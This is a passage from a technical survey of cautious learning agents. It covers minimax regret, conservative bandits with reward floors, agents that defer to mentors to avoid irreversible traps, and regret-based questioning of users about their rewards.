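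Some researchers have stopped estimating regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects tasks by learnability, which is $p(1-p)$ for a task that the student solves with probability $p$. A task scores 0.25 if the student solves it half the time, 0.09 if the student solves it a tenth of the time, and zero if the student never solves it. Selecting tasks by this score therefore avoids unsolvable ones without requiring knowledge of the best policy. But a solvable task that the student always fails also scores zero, so a teacher that uses learnability loses the worst-case guarantee. Mead and colleagues found that the method did poorly in the mazes with keys.

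### Worst-case priors

A designer can also apply minimax regret to an agent that plans with a prior. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) let nature choose the prior that maximises the agent's regret. They decided against having nature minimise the agent's reward, because it could then simply pick a prior under which every reward is zero.

For a bandit with two arms, researchers searched for the prior that maximizes the regret of the best Bayesian policy. When each round counted for 90 per cent as much as the one before, this prior was symmetric between the arms and close to uniform, with slightly more weight near 0 and 1. With more arms, or when later rounds counted for more, it put less weight on extreme values. This fits the lower bound for bandits, where the worst-case gap between the arms shrinks as the horizon grows.

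Giving a Bayesian agent the worst-case prior doesn't make it robust. In the opening example, that prior made the safe and risky options equally good on average, so the agent might always play safe and have a regret of 6 in the good state. The minimax-regret agent's mixture kept its regret below 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues found the same pattern in a problem with two possible environments, where the minimax policy mixed two best replies and had the same regret under every prior.

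They then generated five sets of 16 random environments, each lasting a few rounds. The minimax policy had much lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior. This result mainly confirms that their algorithm works, since a true minimax policy can't have higher worst-case regret than any other policy.

A harder test had infinitely many possible environments, each with five states, two actions and 1,000 rounds. The program could find only an approximate solution, which was not guaranteed to be robust. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried the resulting policy on six different priors and judged it the most robust overall, ahead of the policies that were optimal for the uniform prior and for nature's prior.

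### Random one-shot problems

Galeazzi and Galeazzi (2020), in *The ecological rationality of decision criteria*, simulated a population whose members used different decision rules to play a wide range of randomly generated games against each other. In each game, all the players had the same set of possible probabilities for what their opponent would do. One type averaged these probabilities and maximised expected reward. The others used maximin or one of two forms of minimax regret, which measured regret against a comparator that knew either the opponent's action or only the probabilities of each action.

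Each simulation had 10,000 games, with between 2 and 15 actions and payoffs from 0 to either 50 or 100. In one of them, with three actions and payoffs up to 50, these were the average payoffs against an opponent who used minimax regret with the better-informed comparator:

| Rule | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Expected reward | 32.36 |
| Minimax regret, comparator knows the odds | 32.23 |
| Minimax regret, comparator knows the action | 32.23 |
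| Maximin | 31.79 |

Maximin earned about 1.4 per cent less than the regret rules. Across the simulations, expected reward usually did best when there were five or more actions. Galeazzi and Galeazzi concluded that maximin always seemed to be at a disadvantage, but with many actions and seven possible probability distributions, it sometimes beat the version of minimax regret whose comparator knew only the odds.

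The simulations also covered individual decisions, where the agent was uncertain about the state of the world instead of an opponent. When the true probabilities lay within the range the agent considered possible, maximizing expected reward did best, followed by the version of minimax regret that compares the agent's choice with the best choice given the true probabilities. When the true probabilities lay outside that range, the results were much like those for games.

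The randomly generated problems favour rules that do well on average. Their payoffs fall within a moderate range, and none includes a catastrophe or a deliberately safe option. Minimax regret can behave much like averaging here. With two options, two states and no randomising, for example, it always picks the option with the higher total payoff across the states, as would an agent that maximises expected payoff and thinks the states equally likely. Maximin considers only each option's lowest payoff.

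Each problem also involves only one choice, so the agents never get to use what they learn. The simulations therefore don't test whether a rule leads to useful exploration.

The simulations add up payoffs, so a good result in one problem makes up for a bad one in another. Low payoffs do more harm in a population that multiplies by its payoff each generation. For example, an option that yields 50 in one generation and 1 in the next averages 25.5, slightly more than an option that always yields 25. But over two generations, the first multiplies the population by 50 and the second by 625.

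## Design choices for a cautious learner

A business can have the same problem as a population that multiplies, since good years don't help a firm that has already run out of cash. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10 per cent behind its usual revenue at any point. A company using maximin would keep the old site for ever, while one using UCB would try every new version in the first few rounds. Wu and colleagues instead look for an agent that minimises regret while keeping its total reward above a fraction of what a known default would have earned.

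### A floor on total reward

Let $\mu_0$ be the default arm's average reward and $m_s$ the average reward of the arm the agent pulls in round $s$. After every round $t$, the floor requires

$$m_1+m_2+\cdots+m_t\ \ge\ t\,(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0$$

where $\alpha$ is the slack. The left side minus the right side is the agent's budget. Each round on the default arm adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it, and the agent can spend the budget on trials.

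In the earlier bandit, the safe arm pays 0.5 and the unknown arm pays either 0.9 or 0.1. With the slack set at 10 per cent, the floor rises by 0.45 per round. A trial in round 1 might leave the agent with 0.1, which is below the floor. After seven rounds on the safe arm it has 3.5, so a bad trial would bring its total to 3.6, exactly the floor for eight rounds. The agent therefore tries the unknown arm in round 8. If the arm is good, the agent has missed 0.4 in each of seven rounds, for a regret of 2.8. If the arm is bad, its regret is 0.4. Without a floor, it would try the arm in round 1, and its regret would be at most 0.4.

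| Slack | First trial | Regret if the arm is good (100 rounds) | Regret if the arm is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Round 8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 5% | Round 16 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 1% | Round 80 | 31.6 | 0.4 |
| None | Never | 40 | 0 |

With no slack, the agent behaves like the maximin agent. Any slack lets it try the arm after a wait that does not depend on the horizon. Over a million rounds, a slack of 1 per cent therefore limits regret to 31.6, whereas the maximin agent's regret could be 400,000. The agent has to wait because the floor applies in every round. If only the final total had to meet the floor, the agent could try the arm immediately, because a bad trial would still leave it with 49.6 out of 50.

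When rewards are noisy, the agent doesn't know its exact budget. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses UCB to pick the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. It then calculates the lowest the budget could be after that pull, using the bottom of each arm's confidence interval. If that value is below zero, the agent plays the default arm instead. The bottom of the interval for an untried arm is 0, so in the example the agent would wait until round 10 to try the arm unless it knew that the arm yields at least 0.1.

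The floor adds regret of order at most $KL/(\alpha\mu_0)$, where $K$ is the number of alternatives and $L$ grows only logarithmically with the horizon. In the example, $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ is 20. A cruder plan would be to play the default until the budget covers the largest regret UCB could have, and only then start UCB. That plan multiplies the whole worst-case regret, which grows as $\sqrt T$, by about 20. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid regret of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ in the worst case. For adversarial rewards, their bound on the added regret contains the square of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 400 here, and they left open whether another method could do better.

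### Which floor to choose

Even with a floor on average reward, bad luck can push the company's actual revenue below the floor. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) therefore applies the floor to the actual rewards the agent receives. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the expected reward must meet the floor in every round. This would rule out the unknown arm forever, since a pull might yield 0.1 when the floor is 0.45, and surplus from earlier rounds would not count. The stricter version makes more sense where the agent can move away from the default in small steps, such as when a shop changes a price by 1 per cent.

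A performance floor can increase regret only modestly in practice. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) tests agents that learn which of two items a user prefers. One agent with a floor never fell below 99.1 per cent of the baseline's running total, counting the better item of each pair, and had 1.39 times the regret of the same learner without a floor. Always choosing the baseline item gave 3.5 times the regret of the agent with the floor. The floor increased regret more for another learner, which began at about 86 per cent of the baseline without it and stayed below the required level for about 190 rounds. Adding the floor kept this learner at or above the required level throughout, but multiplied its regret by 2.69.

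*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) objects that a percentage floor allows regret of $\alpha T$, because an agent could meet it while losing 10 per cent for ever. The floor alone does allow this, but Conservative UCB also has a sublinear regret bound. The paper instead proposes letting the agent lose only a constant total amount relative to the baseline, however long it plays. This works when the agent sees every arm's reward, but in a bandit it nearly brings back the freezing problem.

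For example, suppose that arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and arm B with probability 0.49 or 0.51. An agent that may lose at most 1 in total relative to A can pull B only 100 times, on average, in the environment where B is worse, which is far too few to detect so small a difference. By the inequality used earlier for two bandits that look alike, its regret in the other environment is at least $0.008T-1$, or about 8,000 over a million rounds. A percentage floor lets the agent lose more as the horizon grows, so it can keep testing B. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) credits Müller and colleagues with an exception, in which the loss relative to the baseline can stay constant if the baseline itself picks every arm with some positive probability, because playing safe then also provides evidence about all the arms.

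### When one trial can cost too much

Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that methods with a safe fallback generally assume a limit on the damage in any one round and a known margin between the default and the floor. The one-way door in effect breaks the first assumption, because the damage continues after the agent has gone through. Staying out gives a reward of 0.3 per round, while going through gives either 1 or 0 in every later round. With 10 per cent slack, Conservative UCB would go through at round 10, when its accumulated slack covers one round without reward. If the door leads to 0, the agent falls below the floor at round 11 and stays there. An agent that planned ahead would have to stay out for the first 90 per cent of the horizon to be sure of meeting the floor.

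Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to a task policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that the policy does well in the most familiar situation and that its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. If the limit is 5 per unit of distance, committing at a distance of 0.1 from the most familiar situation can lose at most 0.5. The agent commits only inside a trusted region around that situation, and stops committing wherever it has already seen harm.

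Two theorems limit what this approach can achieve. An algorithm that always commits in its first round can have infinite expected regret, which rules out trying everything once at the start, as UCB does. If every situation is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because it can't find out whether committing is worthwhile without risking a huge loss.

### Asking someone who knows

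An advisor can greatly reduce regret in the door problem. Suppose the advisor never goes through a bad door, and goes through a good one with probability at least 0.1 in any round when the agent hands over control. The agent hands over control for the first 100 rounds and then stays wherever it is. If the door is bad, the advisor stays out and there is no regret. If the door is good, the advisor waits at most nine rounds on average, which adds at most 6.3 to expected regret, and the chance of still being outside after 100 rounds is below 1 in 30,000. Over 10,000 rounds, the largest expected regret is about 6.5, compared with at least 2,100 for every policy without an advisor.

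*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a general result of this kind. It assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and takes a best long-run action with at least some small probability. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's habits. At intervals it samples a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that is best under it. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor act for that round. The agent also drops hypotheses that have become very improbable, because it would never stop deferring to the advisor if it kept them.

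If the agent discounts the future so that roughly the next $H$ rounds matter, its regret is of order $H^{3/4}$ and the number of rounds it hands over to the advisor is of order $H^{1/4}$. For $H=10{,}000$ these are 1,000 and 10, before constants, which are large. The regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, which alone is a factor of 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. The advisor can perform quite poorly. One who acts at random among safe actions is good enough, and the agent learns which of those actions is best.

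### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, start from maximin instead. Their agent ranks models of the world by how probable it thinks they are and keeps the top ones until their total probability exceeds $\beta$. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among those models. With $\beta=0.95$ and even odds on whether the unknown arm pays 0.9 or 0.1, both models stay in the set, so the agent won't pull the arm and leaves the exploring to a mentor. If the mentor pulls it and gets 0.9, the bad model drops out and the agent can then pull the arm itself.

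The agent decides when to defer by sampling one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, then calculating the value that mentor would achieve in that world. If this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring goes to zero, but they give no rate for either. Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, provided a computer can recognise it within limits set by the agent's class of models. Let $w_E$ be the agent's initial probability for a world just like the real one, except that all reward stops once $E$ happens. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

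$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

Until $E$ happens, no evidence can distinguish this imagined world from the real one, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking it into account and avoids $E$. If $w_E$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.9999, the bound is 1 per cent. The most attractive feature of the result is that nobody has to describe the disaster in advance. But the theorem applies equally to events that people would welcome, so the agent is unlikely to be the first to try a new cure. Computing the agent's beliefs is also intractable unless the class of models is very simple.

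This agent looks a lot like an infra-Bayesian one, since both use maximin. In an online exchange, Kosoy argued that the two approaches solve different problems. On this view, the agent's pessimism is a way to avoid traps and assumes that the true environment is on its list, while infra-Bayesianism deals with environments that aren't on the list and has little to do with traps. The reply was that the proofs differ in this way but the rule for choosing actions is similar, and Kosoy agreed that there might be a way to merge the approaches.

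The distinction matters in the door example. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent has one hypothesis that the door leads to a reward of 1 per round, and another that it may lead to anything from 0 to 1. If the first hypothesis has a probability above 0.3, going in has a higher prior-weighted guarantee than staying out, so this agent may well walk into a trap. Cohen and Hutter's agent would wait for the mentor if its set included a model with a bad door. If no model in the set described what was really behind the door, their theorem would give no protection.

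### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

It is hard to list the possible worlds for a surgical robot or a self-driving car. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not require such a list. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. The goal is to bring its total chance of catastrophe over the whole horizon as close as possible to the mentor's. A per-round average that goes to zero wouldn't be enough, because a single crash can be irreversible.

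An agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is not generally guaranteed to avoid catastrophe. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, split into many small sections, and the right action in one section reveals nothing about the right action in the next. The agent has to guess in any section where it has never asked. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks add up until catastrophe is almost certain, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

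One design assumes that the agent can ask a mentor whose policy comes from a class that an ordinary online learner could learn. It also assumes that advice carries over to similar inputs, so that reusing it at a distance $d$ adds at most $Ld$ to the risk, for some constant $L$. The agent keeps weights on the policies the mentor might have and usually follows one of them. It asks for help when the current input is too far from every input for which the mentor recommended the action that policy would take. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance rule limits the risk each one adds. When a single number describes the input, the number of questions over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{5/6}$ and the added risk shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$. For a million rounds, that means about 100,000 questions and an added risk of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

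*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to environments where the agent moves between states, can't always go back, and has to earn reward as well as stay safe. Regret and the number of questions are now both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Over a million rounds this is about 32,000 for one dimension and 530,000 for ten, so with ten dimensions the agent would ask for help in more than half of all rounds. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when $n$ is large, and add that the agent needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which nobody has.

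| Method | Guarantee | Requests for help | Assumed of the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative learning | Regret against the best policy of order $H^{3/4}$ | Order $H^{1/4}$ | Never enters a trap, and sometimes takes a best action |
| Pessimist with a mentor | At least the mentor's value in the limit, and a small chance of causing anything new | Probability goes to zero at no stated rate | Follows a policy on the agent's list, and doesn't cause the disaster |
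| Asking when unfamiliar | Regret against the mentor of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | The same order | Follows a learnable policy whose advice carries over to similar states |

The last column matters most, because an agent that trusts a bad helper can do worse than one with no helper. In simulations for *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), an expert who chose blindly among the wrong actions at worst failed to help the learner. An adversarial expert, whose choices suited a world other than the real one, raised the learner's regret above that of an agent with no information.

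### When to question the user

So far the agent has known what counts as reward, but it may be unsure what its user wants. It can't learn this from trials if it never observes the user's satisfaction. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a minimax-regret problem in which the environments differ only in their rewards, and each answer from the user rules out some of these environments. The agent finds the minimax-regret policy for the rewards that are still possible. If that policy's largest regret is small enough, the agent acts on it. Otherwise it asks the user whether some reward is at least a certain amount.

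Suppose an agent knows only that the user values option A at between 3 and 5, B at between 0 and 10, and D at between −100 and 0. If it must pick one without asking the user anything, a maximin agent picks A, which guarantees 3. If it can ask first, but asks only about the option it means to choose, it may learn that A is worth exactly 4 without ever asking about B, which might be worth 10.

An agent using minimax regret starts with B, because A could fall 7 short of B while B could fall only 5 short of A. It asks the user whether B is worth at least 5. If the user says yes, B is at least as good as A and the agent can stop, even with only a rough idea of either value. If the user says no, the agent switches to A, which can now fall at most 2 short of B. It should ask again only if a possible gain of 2 is worth more than the user's time. It never asks about D, which can't be the best option.

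In problems with many states, Regan and Boutilier choose each question by looking at two policies, the agent's own and the rival that makes its regret largest. They multiply the width of each reward's range of possible values by how often either policy would collect that reward, then ask about the midpoint of the range with the largest product. They compared this method with maximin on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. With minimax regret, the agent found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. About 68 per cent of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the ranges, remained. Always asking about the widest range left only 16 per cent but reduced regret more slowly.

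The minimax-regret agent even had a higher guaranteed reward than the maximin agent, except at the very start. The maximin agent maximized that guarantee given what it knew, but it learned less from its questions. The same thing happened when the agent had to divide computing resources between two servers, a problem with 900 combinations of state and action. The minimax-regret agent reduced regret almost to zero after 200 questions and asked questions about 12 per cent of the combinations, whereas the maximin agent asked questions about 68 per cent.

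These experiments assume truthful answers, and computing the exact regret was feasible only for small problems, though an approximation was off by well under 10 per cent on average. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) raises two further problems. The designer can see how much regret remains after each answer but can't tell in advance how many questions the method will need. And low regret on one set of options doesn't mean the agent has learned the user's values. In the example, suppose the user has said that B is worth at least 5, and someone then adds an option known to be worth 7. B could now be 2 worse than the new option or 3 better, so the agent has to resume asking questions.

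A Bayesian agent could learn the values themselves. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) asks the question it expects to reveal the most about the user's rewards, and allows for people who overlook some feature when they answer. But an informative question may not help with the decision. If every value in a range is equally likely, asking whether the true value is above the midpoint yields one bit of information, whether the question concerns A, B or D. The robot might therefore ask about D, which helps only if A and B later become unavailable. Regret-based questions seem better for a single decision, while a robot that will face many different menus has more reason to learn the values.

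Neither approach helps if the user has too few signals to distinguish the possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers a person who knows the current goal and signals it to an assistant. Suppose there are three possible goals but only two signals, and nature chooses each goal after watching how the pair communicate. The best fixed convention in hindsight would succeed in two rounds out of three, but nature can limit any learning method to success in about half the rounds, so the pair's regret over $T$ rounds is at least $T/6$.

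### What to learn and what to guard against

With all these methods, the designer decides which uncertainties the agent should resolve and which it should only protect itself from. A useful test is whether a trial would reveal the answer, and how much reward it could lose. Pulling the arm that yields either 0.9 or 0.1 reveals which it is and loses at most 0.4, so the agent should try it, perhaps under a floor. Going through the door also reveals the answer, but the possible loss grows with the horizon, so the agent should learn about the door from somebody else. If an opponent can choose afresh every round, a trial doesn't reveal what it will do next, so maximin is reasonable. To learn the user's goals, the agent may need to ask questions rather than run trials.

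The designer makes this choice partly by setting numbers such as the slack $\alpha$, the pessimism level $\beta$ and the distance at which a state counts as unfamiliar, and partly by splitting or merging hypotheses. The hardest cases are actions that nobody has tried, because the designer may not know whether the agent could undo them. A floor doesn't help with that, and a mentor helps only if they know whether the action can be undone.
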